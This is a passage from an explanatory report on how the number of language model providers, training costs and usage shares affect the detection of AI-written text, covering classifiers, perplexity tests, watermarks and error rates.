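# Few language model providers or many: how market concentration affects the detection of AI-written text

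## How AI-written text is detected, and why the number of providers might matter

AI-text detection means judging whether a language model or a person wrote a given text. Schools use detection software on essays, publishers use it on manuscripts, and some online platforms offer it to their readers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies that offer text-generating AI to make its output detectable. In this report, a *detector* is any procedure for making this judgment, from a commercial program that looks only at the text to a check that requires the help of the company behind the model.

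The difficulty of detecting AI-written text depends partly on how many different models people use. If nearly all of it comes from a few models, a detector has few styles to learn and a regulator has few companies to deal with. Both tasks are harder if the text comes from thousands of models, many of which users have altered to their own taste.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can use, may have 128,000 entries. The model computes the probability that each token comes next in a text. The program then picks one, usually with some randomness (this is *sampling*), adds it to the text and repeats the process. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), "overcast" and "grey" are both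 likely to follow "The weather today was cold and", while "sugary" is not, and a random number determines which of the likely words appears. A page of prose contains hundreds of such choices, each shaped by the model's probabilities.

Those probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model's parameters (also called weights: the numbers that determine its behaviour) start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them over a vast collection of documents, mostly from the internet. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, the aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

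−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token tᵢ, given all the tokens before it. The sum shrinks as the model's predictions improve. This training produces a *base model*, which continues any text in the style of its training data. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Much of an assistant's characteristic tone comes from post-training.

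*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and a *customised model* is one that somebody has fine-tuned for their own purpose or style. A *provider* is a company or group that trains a language model and offers it as a service or releases it. A provider that keeps the weights private controls the sampling, and users see only the output text, though some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run it, change the sampling and train it further. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading private models, those with the best general ability at the time.

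### Three ways to detect its text

A *classifier* is a detector that has learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing, much as a spam filter learns from labelled mail. Max Spero, chief executive of the detection company Pangram, described how his company trains one to the podcast host Patrick McKenzie in *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram’s Max Spero* (2026). For each human text in its collection, such as a restaurant review or a 500-word essay on *Moby-Dick*, Pangram asks a language model to write a counterpart on the same subject, then trains the classifier to tell the two apart. Because the two texts match in topic and length, the classifier has to rely on how they are written. It needs samples from the *source model* (the model that wrote the text) or a similar one, but it doesn't need access to that model's workings or anyone's permission. A classifier is less accurate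 on text unlike its training examples, as the statistician Ambuj Tewari (2025) points out in *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good …*, so its makers have to keep collecting samples as new models appear.

A *probability test* runs the text through a language model and measures how well the model predicts each token. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is the exponential of the sum above divided by N. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty was that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Machine text tends to score low because sampling favours probable words, but some human text scores low too. Pangram, which makes a rival kind of detector, points out that perplexity detectors flag the Declaration of Independence as AI-written, because it appears so often in training data that models can predict every word. The test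 also works best with the source model's own probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get for a private model, though another model's probabilities may be good enough. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans and colleagues (2024) presented a probability test that carries over from one source model to another. They guessed that it does so because modern models have nearly identical components and learn from much the same web pages.

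The remaining approach needs the provider's help. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that anyone with a secret key can test for. Alternatively, the provider can store what its model writes and compare a suspect text with the record. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's voluntary guide to its new law, calls for signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and makes stored records optional. However, a key detects only the watermark it was made for. Anthropic notes that its key can show that its model Claude was probably involved in a text, but not that a person or another company's model wrote it.

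The limits of all three approaches therefore depend on where the text comes from. *Coverage* is the share of the AI text in question that comes from models a detector has learned or a provider has marked.

### Errors and base rates

A detector's *false-positive rate* is the share of human texts that it wrongly calls AI-written. Its *false-negative rate* is the share of AI texts that it misses. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a text counts as AI-written. With a stricter cut-off, a detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts.

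A teacher most wants to know how likely it is that a flagged essay was written by AI. That depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all essays that are AI-written. For example, AI might have written 100 of 1,000 essays and students the other 900, with a detector that catches 90 of the 100. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9 of the student essays, so 9 of its 99 flags, or one in eleven, are wrong. If the rate is 0.01%, it flags 0.09 student essays on average, or about one per eleven batches of this size. In *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*, the blogger Sean Goedecke does the same calculation for a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of essay, and finds that half of its flags are wrong.

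| False-positive rate | AI essays flagged (of 100) | Honest essays flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

If only 1% of the essays are AI-written, the detector with the 1% false-positive rate catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10 human-written ones. A base rate near 10% is realistic in at least one setting. According to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), University of Maryland researchers found AI text in more than 9% of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, though they used the detector Pangram to identify it.

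Spero claims a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, for Pangram. He and his co-founder had earlier reported a similar rate in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024). They searched millions of human documents for those that an early version of the classifier wrongly flagged, generated an AI counterpart for each, and retrained the classifier on both. On human texts held back from this process, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

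The number of source models mainly affects how often a detector misses AI-written text. A new model does not change how people write, so the false-positive rate stays the same unless the detector's makers loosen the cut-off to catch the new model's text. But a published false-negative rate holds only for the kind of AI text used in the test. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that the field has no agreed definition of the text it is trying to detect, and that detectors usually target text produced by common, direct prompts, which is a small part of what the models can write.

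### The argument from few providers

The case for thinking that concentration helps detection has four steps and a reservation.

1. Training a leading model costs so much that few providers can do it.
2. Most AI-written text comes from those providers' models.
3. Those models write in recognisable ways.
4. So a detector need learn, or a law need bind, only a few sources.
5. Public weights and customised models could undo 2, 3 or 4.

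Spero comes closest to holding the whole argument. He told McKenzie that Pangram cannot determine whether any language model ever produced a given text, because someone could train a model to do practically anything, even to output a single token. The company therefore aims to detect only leading models in wide use. He puts their number at a "couple dozen" and calls detection "a very tractable problem" as long as that number stays limited. He says little about training costs and takes the small number of models as his starting point. He does give a reason for premise 2. People who want to escape detection still start with a strong model because they need coherent text, and then they run that text through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to hide its origin. An obscure model might let them skip the humanizer, but it would write worse.

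Spero has a stake in this because Pangram sells a detector. CJR reports that the company raised nine million dollars in July 2026 and has a partnership with the newsletter platform Substack. It is therefore unlikely to say publicly that detecting AI-written text is hopeless.

Goedecke sells no detector and is rude about the industry, which makes his agreement more interesting. In what he calls the "optimistic case", post-training pushes all strong models towards the same tone, which a classifier can learn. Technically skilled users could turn to open models with less of this training, but he guesses, without offering data, that 99% of users will just use ChatGPT or Claude, especially if they are lazy enough to cheat. A fairly simple detector of that prose style would therefore work most of the time. Goedecke finds this argument fairly compelling for anyone content with a 90% success rate.

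He also thinks nothing intrinsic separates machine prose from human prose. A model trained on Shakespeare would sound like Shakespeare, and a thousand models trained on different data would have no common style. If he is right, detectors work because of which models happen to exist and who uses them, and they could stop working even if the models didn't become more capable.

Premise 3 combines two claims, to which Goedecke and Pangram give different weight. The first is that each model has its own habits. Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) relies on this claim, arguing that however able a model becomes, it is still a single author whose huge output provides plenty of text for training a detector. On this claim alone, the number of models matters a great deal, because somebody has to gather samples from each. The second claim, on which Goedecke's case rests, is that the models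 resemble one another. To the extent that they do, a detector trained on ten of them may recognise text from an eleventh it was not trained on, and the number of models matters less.

The reservation in premise 5 predates both men's versions of the argument. In their 2024 survey, *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text*, Tang, Chuang and Hu observed that detection methods assume a developer who controls the model and offers it as a service to many users. Provider-side methods such as watermarks depend on this most directly. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model or change its sampling until the watermark is gone, and it is hard to require every open model to mark its text. Tang, Chuang and Hu foresaw individuals owning and customising their own models. They also expected classifiers to fail as models improved, leaving watermarks as the only reliable tool. Classifiers have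 not failed in this way so far. When the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, the detectors caught nearly all the text that leading models wrote from a plain prompt.

Emi and Spero wrote that detection built on watermarks was impractical because unmarked open models were already in circulation, and they favoured a classifier instead. European lawmakers have since required providers large and small to mark their output. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories to the code by the end of July 2026, including organisations that only use AI systems. The law's practical reach depends on how much of the text comes from companies that comply, and Bontcheva and colleagues judged detection without a mark too immature to satisfy the law by itself.

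These camps disagree about how much an open model has to differ from familiar ones before a classifier can no longer detect its text. Spero told McKenzie that a new open model usually learns from the same public web collections as its predecessors, or from text that ChatGPT or Claude wrote, and so ends up sounding like them. That is a reasonable assumption about developers who want a good general model cheaply, but it is less obviously true of someone who fine-tunes a model specifically to remove the familiar style.

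## Why training costs leave few providers of leading models

Premise 1 rests on the cost of training a leading model, which depends on what one counts. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives figures of $40 million, $90 million and $800 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

The $40 million covers only the *final training run*, which produced the released model. It includes electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run, but not the hardware's full price, because the chips remain useful afterward. Hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as newer chips do more per dollar. The $90 million is the hardware cost of the whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, and the $800 million is the price of buying all the hardware outright. A company that already owns enough chips can budget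 using the lower figures, but a newcomer that has to buy them needs roughly $800 million.

### What the money buys

On average, chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a final training run, other server components 29%, the network connecting the servers 17% and energy 9%. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost. These staff figures are rough because they had to infer working hours from the lists of contributors that companies published. They left out the cost of acquiring data and of the buildings that house the servers.

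They also found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 for models that ranked in the top ten for computing power at release. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The actual increase looks slower. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, or about a doubling each year. The earlier trend would have produced an eighteenfold rise over the same period, though both calculations rest on uncertain estimates for individual models.

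The final training run is a small part of the cost, however. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on these runs with three companies' total spending on computing power ("compute") for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which 9.6% went on final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

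More recent figures cover whole companies. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development budget at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than twenty times the cost of a $400 million training run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it overstates what a rival would need to train a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026.

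Renting computers instead of buying them does not remove the cost barrier. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic has mostly avoided paying such sums itself. Its filing for a stock market listing shows capital spending of only $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). But the filing also lists $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. A supplier would be unlikely to accept a commitment of that size from a company without large revenues or very patient investors.

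### Why a high fixed cost favours large sellers

A provider pays for training once per model, however many people use it. This is a *fixed cost*. Running the model costs something for every answer, which makes that a *variable cost*. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of answers sold and c the cost of running the model for one answer, then

average cost per answer = F/q + c

The second term is small. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 per 100,000 tokens for its GPT-4o model. Korinek and Vipra (2024) considered this price close to the running cost in *Concentrating Intelligence*, so a 500-token answer cost about half a cent to generate. The table uses that value for c, and its other figures are invented: two sellers each spend $1 billion on training and charge 2 cents an answer.

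| | Large seller | Small seller |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sold | 200 billion | 5 billion |
| Training cost per answer (F/q) | 0.5 cents | 20 cents |
| Running cost per answer (c) | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Average cost per answer | 1 cent | 20.5 cents |
| Result | $2 billion profit | $925 million loss |

The small seller could have an equally good model and equally efficient machines and still lose nearly all its money. To break even, it would have to charge ten times the going price.

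Real accounts also show small sellers spending far more on research computing relative to revenue, although they spend far less in total. By Epoch AI's figures, which for Anthropic rest on press reports, Anthropic spent 91 cents on research computing for every dollar of revenue in 2025. MiniMax spent $2.68 per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of that year, and Z.ai spent $6.78 in the first six. The exact ratios should be read with caution, because all three companies were growing fast and young companies normally spend ahead of their sales.

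The same reasoning limits how many sellers a market can support. Suppose that n equal firms share M answers at a price p. Each earns (p − c)M/n before training costs, and survives only if that covers F. So

n ≤ (p − c)M/F

If the firms together sell 400 billion answers at the prices above, they earn a total of $6 billion before training costs. Six firms can survive if training costs $1 billion each, but only two if it costs $3 billion each. If demand then doubles and prices stay the same, four can survive.

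Economists call an industry a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. They attributed this to the cost structure described above and to economies of scope. One company can adapt a single model to copy-editing, programming and travel planning more cheaply than three companies could each train a model for one of those tasks.

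### Chips, data, staff and customers

Even a well-funded newcomer cannot immediately buy everything it needs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Google depends less on Nvidia because it designs its own chips, but doing so requires an enormous investment.

Established companies also have an advantage in data and staff. Good public text is running short, and many publishers no longer give it away. By one count, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Companies such as Google and Meta can also use what people post on their own platforms. Newcomers have to hire experienced engineers away from the leading companies, usually by paying them more, and those engineers prefer employers that already have plenty of chips.

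A new provider then has to find customers. Google and Microsoft can add a model to office software that people already use, and people tend to keep using the same chatbot out of habit. These advantages affect q in the formula as much as model quality does, so a better model with few users may have a higher average cost than a worse one with many.

### Why several firms still compete

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek described a market in which GPT-4 was clearly ahead. When they revised their analysis a little over a year later, they wrote that this was no longer true. Sixteen developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as proof that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". In a popular ranking where users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, the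 leading model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the one in fourth place.

When products are that similar, customers choose the cheapest, and sellers may cut prices until they cover little more than the variable cost. Economists call this *Bertrand competition*, and Korinek and Vipra thought AI prices were close to it. In the inequality above, p then approaches c, and the number of firms that can recover their training costs falls towards zero. Fierce competition can therefore lead to concentration once investors stop funding the losses. Korinek and Vipra compared this with the early internet platforms, where many entrants lost money for years and a few survivors later earned monopoly profits. They also saw signs of a shake-out in AI. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a struggling developer, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

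They gave reasons for doubting that the market would end up with one firm. A social network is worth more to each user when others join, but one person's ChatGPT subscription adds little to the value of another's. Demand might also grow as fast as the cost of training, and then the number of viable firms would not have to shrink. They left open whether demand or cost would grow faster.

At least one company's revenue has since overtaken its computing costs. Anthropic took in 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, Tully reports, it had $11.6 billion in revenue against $5.6 billion in computing costs. Its adjusted operating profit for the half-year was $1.62 billion, though that excludes pay in company shares. One profitable half-year doesn't show that Anthropic can keep paying for its models, particularly with $441 billion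 of payments that it can't cancel. But it is evidence against the view that price competition must leave every provider unable to pay for its models.

Korinek and Vipra also described how the market could return to a single leader. AI models help write the code for their successors, so the developer with the best internal model may improve faster than its rivals and widen its lead. In late 2025, Epoch AI still counted five developers at the frontier of computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The difference between five developers and one matters little for detection, because a detector's makers can collect samples from all five.

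### Catching up costs less than leading

Last year's leading model keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. If hardware loses 28% of its value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, the computing that cost $40 million for GPT-4 would cost about $15 million three years later. Better training methods also reduce the amount of computing needed. Total spending still rises because the leaders use the savings to buy more computing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in the use of AI, which is growing faster than the cost of computing is falling.

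The best-known evidence that developers can catch up cheaply comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its technical report on the V3 model, published in December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the report, this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips.

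V3's cost should therefore be compared with the $40 million for GPT-4's final run, not with a leading company's annual budget. Even that comparison understates the difference, because Cottier and colleagues' estimates were about twice as high on average when based on rental prices. On that basis, GPT-4's run might have cost $80 million, some fourteen times as much as that of V3, a better model released 21 months later. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the rest of its research computing. If V3's final run took up a similar share of that computing as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, a rough guess for the total is $25 million to $58 million, before salaries. Many companies could afford that, but V3 was not the best model of its day, and DeepSeek could learn from earlier developers.

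Denain and Wu explain how such learning saves money. A leader has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale. Followers can read the published research, pick up rumours, study the leader's model from outside, or be encouraged by knowing that something is possible. They should then need fewer experiments, so final runs should make up more of their research spending. The evidence for this is mixed. The share spent on final runs was more than twice as high at MiniMax as at OpenAI, but without MiniMax's video model it drops to about 12%, which is close to OpenAI's share. Z.ai's share was also close to OpenAI's.

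A follower can also train its model on text written by a leading model, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. If each contained 1,000 tokens of output, the text would cost about $130,000 at the price OpenAI charged in late 2024. Even if the answers were ten times longer, the cost would be about 1% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. Distillation gives a follower good training examples for little money, but the follower still has to pay for its own computing, and somebody else has to build the better model first. The follower's model also tends to pick up some of the leading model's style.

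Distillation can also make it less profitable to develop a leading model. The follower bears only a fraction of the fixed cost that the leader bears in full, so it can undercut the leader's price. If this discouraged leaders from investing, followers would soon have less to copy. For now, the leaders continue to spend more each year.

Premise 1 still holds for leading models despite these savings, but the savings weaken its link with the rest of the argument. Writing a passable school essay does not require the best model. Many more organisations can afford to train a model of GPT-4's standard than can afford to compete with OpenAI. If a model of that standard is good enough, the argument depends on whether people use these organisations' models.

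### When a provider gives the model away

The most serious objection to premise 1 is that a provider that releases its model's weights has paid the fixed cost of training once for everybody. This objection holds even if training stays expensive. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's, so Korinek and Vipra note that the ideal price for the public is zero.

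In the earlier example, the small seller needed to recover $1 billion from 5 billion answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and spends $100,000 on fine-tuning it would have an average cost of 2.5 cents per answer after selling only 5 million answers, a thousandth as many. Someone who uses the model unchanged pays only for running it. The economies of scale that keep newcomers out of training hardly affect sellers who start from an open-weight model.

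Giving away a model that is so expensive to train can make commercial sense. Meta, the most prominent early example, earns its money from advertising on its social networks, so free copies of its Llama models did not undercut its main business. Meta had also started late. Korinek and Vipra argue that the first Llama was clearly behind the best models of early 2023, and that openness was then the only way for Meta to matter in the market. Outside researchers went on to build many fine-tuned versions. Meta kept one restriction in its licence, excluding companies with more than 700 million monthly users so that rival social networks could not benefit.

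Other firms earn money from what people need in order to use a model. Epoch AI lists cloud computing and advertising among the ways China's leading AI companies profit indirectly from their models. A cloud company can give away a model's weights and charge for the machines that run it. Nvidia, which offers models and a platform for customising them, benefits when more people need chips.

A government that funds a model doesn't need to recover the cost from customers. It may want its universities and companies to have a model that no foreign supplier can withdraw, or one that supports its languages better. A large international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an early open-weight model that covers 46 languages, on a French public supercomputer. A government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi developed Falcon, which beat the first Llama on some tests.

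None of these motives guarantees that the best models will be open. A latecomer that catches up can start charging, and a government may hesitate to release a model it considers dangerous. But a provider cannot recall weights people have already downloaded, so the stock of capable free models can only grow.

There is also no shortage of machines to run the models on. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most computing power together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Companies that rent out compute or run their own models hold much of the rest.

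In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers of leading models, with many others fine-tuning or deploying those models and intense competition among models behind the leaders. Evidence since then suggests they were roughly right. Few organisations can train a leading model from scratch, but a great many can run or adapt one. An adapted model still needs a base model that somebody paid to train, so thousands of customised models may be built on a few dozen expensive ones.

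## How concentrated the production of AI text is

Premise 2 is that most AI-written text comes from a few providers' models. Testing it requires counting text, but most of the available figures are for users, visits, downloads, or tokens that include a model's input as well as its output. Thousands of customised models built on a few dozen base models could also be counted as thousands of sources of text or as only a handful.

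These counts can differ greatly. A website may hold a million models, most of them adaptations of other models, while five companies' chatbots produce nearly all the AI text that a teacher or an editor sees.

### Measuring concentration

Economists measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the squared shares. If sᵢ is the share of source i, written as a fraction, then

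H = Σ sᵢ²

H is 1 when one source supplies everything, and 1/n when n sources have equal shares. Its inverse, 1/H, is the *effective number of sources*, which is the number of sources with equal shares that would give the same H as the real market.

Suppose five providers in an invented market write 60%, 15%, 10%, 8% and 7% of all AI text. The sum of their squared shares is H = 0.36 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0064 + 0.0049 = 0.4038, and 1/H is about 2.5. The market is therefore about as concentrated as one with two and a half equal providers.

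The effective number of sources depends on what counts as a source. If each provider offered two equally popular models, H would halve and the effective number of models would be about 5. If all five providers had fine-tuned the same base model, the effective number of base models would be 1. For detection, the number that matters is how many distinguishable styles there are, which could be close to either figure.

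The effective number is also insensitive to small sources. If a thousand customised models shared the last 7% equally, the effective number would still be 2.5. But a detector that had learned only the four larger providers' models would cover 93%, and its makers would need samples from a thousand more models to cover the rest.

Published figures often give only the leader's share, s, but that is enough for a rough estimate of the effective number. H is at least s², because the other squared shares can only add to s². H is at most s, because no share is larger than s and the shares add up to 1. The effective number, 1/H, therefore lies between 1/s and 1/s².

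### Users and visits

ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in July 2026, according to internal OpenAI data reported in Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026). It has since passed a billion (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). The two figures are not comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month. Many people also use both apps.

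ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time in June 2026 while Gemini gained, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a market that is both growing and fragmenting, based on a report by the web-traffic company Similarweb, which also found a 540% rise in visits to Claude. The chatbot market has become less concentrated, but it is still very concentrated, since a leader with 49% of the market implies an effective number of providers between 2.0 and 4.2.

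Counts of users and visits are a poor measure of how much text AI produces. Someone who asks for a recipe counts as much as someone who generates twenty essays. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, describes one estimate of 76 billion AI sessions a month, whose compilers can no longer reliably compare search-related AI use with ordinary search engines. Visit counts also miss text that other companies' software requests directly from a model. That business brings in about 45% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*.

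### Tokens

Software usually accesses a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets it send text and receive an answer. The service OpenRouter passes such requests to hundreds of models from many companies and publishes how many tokens each model handles.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter. Open-weight models grew to about a third of the platform's tokens by late 2025. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found a similar split in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Closed models, whose weights the provider keeps private, handled about 80% of tokens and earned 96% of revenue, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*.

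The open-weight market became more varied during 2025. DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens fell from nearly 80% early in the year to 40% by the end, according to the investor Tunguz (2025). Aubakirova and colleagues found that no open-weight model consistently held more than about a quarter of these tokens.

Both patterns reversed within a year. Tunguz reported that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens he could classify by mid-2026. Total traffic grew from 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and much of the growth went to DeepSeek. The table shows the ten most-used models, grouped by developer, in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the thirty days to early December 2026.

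| Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Share of the top ten's tokens | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 387.7 | 61.4% | 0.3774 |
| Z.ai | 67.7 | 10.7% | 0.0115 |
| Tencent | 56.6 | 9.0% | 0.0080 |
| OpenAI | 32.9 | 5.2% | 0.0027 |
| Anthropic | 32.2 | 5.1% | 0.0026 |
| Moonshot AI | 18.5 | 2.9% | 0.0009 |
| MiniMax | 18.3 | 2.9% | 0.0008 |
| Nvidia | 17.2 | 2.7% | 0.0007 |

H is 0.405, so the effective number of developers is 2.5, which happens to match the invented example. Counting the ten models separately gives 3.3. These figures leave out the less popular models, which handled 38% of all tokens in the week to 22 November. But even if countless tiny developers had supplied that 38%, the effective number of developers for the week would have been only about 6.4. The move away from closed models did not spread usage across many developers.

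OpenRouter's figures are weak evidence about prose. By late 2025, the average request contained more than 6,000 tokens of input and produced about 400 tokens of output, so the model wrote only about one token in sixteen. The output includes reasoning that a reader may never see. Programming accounted for more than half of all tokens.

The platform also covers an unusual part of the market. Yicai Global points out that the platform's figures exclude consumer apps, the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and models that companies run on their own machines. They therefore don't count a student's use of ChatGPT in a browser.

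A figure from Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for businesses, is harder to reconcile with premise 2. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks announced it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on its customers' customised models. OpenRouter handles about 30 trillion a day across all models. Customised models are therefore already in use on a very large scale. However, the announcement does not include the number of separate models or how much of their output is prose, and Lambert calls all current measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

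### Uploads and downloads

Production looks most fragmented when measured by the number of models. Hugging Face is the main website where developers publish open-weight models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) groups 1.86 million models from the site into family trees, each with a base model at the root and its adaptations as branches.

Most of these models have few users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the site's downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. More than half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together they made up 2.4% of the total. Just 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site, accounted for half of all downloads.

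Model downloads have nonetheless spread across more developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. The share of developers outside the top twenty later rose from 20% to more than 50%, even though Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of its base model. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models became popular.

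Much of this spread is among models that don't generate text. It began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted to particular artistic styles. In 2025, text-generating models accounted for only about 20% of downloads in the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined closely.

Downloads also measure use poorly. Some automated software repeatedly downloads an old model that hardly anyone uses, while a company can download a model once and generate billions of tokens with it. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, often compressing them to run on cheaper machines, had over 22% of recent downloads. Compression should alter a model's style much less than fine-tuning does, so for detection, a repackaged model probably doesn't count as a new source.

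### Essays, spam and fiction

A more direct method would be to collect AI-written text from the web or from submitted work and attribute each piece to a model. This seems feasible for familiar models. Spero told McKenzie that he could distinguish Claude's text from ChatGPT's just by the shape of the paragraphs and sentences. But a classifier would miss some text from models it did not recognise, so the count would probably overstate the share of familiar ones.

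People choose different models for different kinds of writing, so no single set of market shares would suit every use of a detector. A teacher, for example, needs to know which models students use, and the best available evidence is indirect. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of Similarweb data, reports that 83.5% of the visitors who reach the typical university website from a chatbot come from ChatGPT, compared with 39.6% at news sites. If essays followed the same pattern, the effective number of providers behind them would be at most 1.4. Website visits don't measure essay writing, and applicants and researchers visit university sites too, but the figure fits Goedecke's guess that students who cheat mostly use the famous chatbots.

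Job applications may be similar. When Pangram began hiring, Spero noticed that many of the cover letters looked alike. He explained that ChatGPT and Claude each use a standard template when given little information about the applicant.

Spammers have little reason to pay for a leading model to write short messages. Spero described startups that promise to get a brand mentioned on Reddit and then use bots to reply to people's posts, at a cost of fractions of a penny.

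People rely more on open-weight models for fiction. Aubakirova and colleagues classified about 52% of open-weight tokens as *role-play*, a category that covers interactive stories, conversations with invented characters and adult content. They suggest that these users choose open-weight models because the models often have weaker content filters and are easier to customise. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. A novelist who wants violent or sexual scenes might choose an open-weight model for the same reasons. But most role-play is private conversation, so it is only weak evidence about the manuscripts publishers receive.

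People who run influence campaigns, in which fake accounts spread political messages, have a further reason to avoid the main providers. A provider can close their accounts and may keep records of what they generated. Running an open-weight model on their own machines removes both risks. But a campaign that needs fluent text in many languages may accept those risks to get a better model.

Figures for the average user therefore don't reliably describe people who want to avoid detection. In another invented example, students submit 1,000 AI-written essays. Of these, 950 come from students who take no precautions, and 98% of those essays were written with a model the detector has learned. The other 50 come from students who try to avoid detection, and half of those were written with an unfamiliar model. The detector then covers 95.6% of all the essays but only 50% of those from students trying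 to avoid it. A school that mainly wants to discourage casual cheating can rely on the overall figure, but it would mislead an investigator looking for a covert campaign.

### What could change the shares

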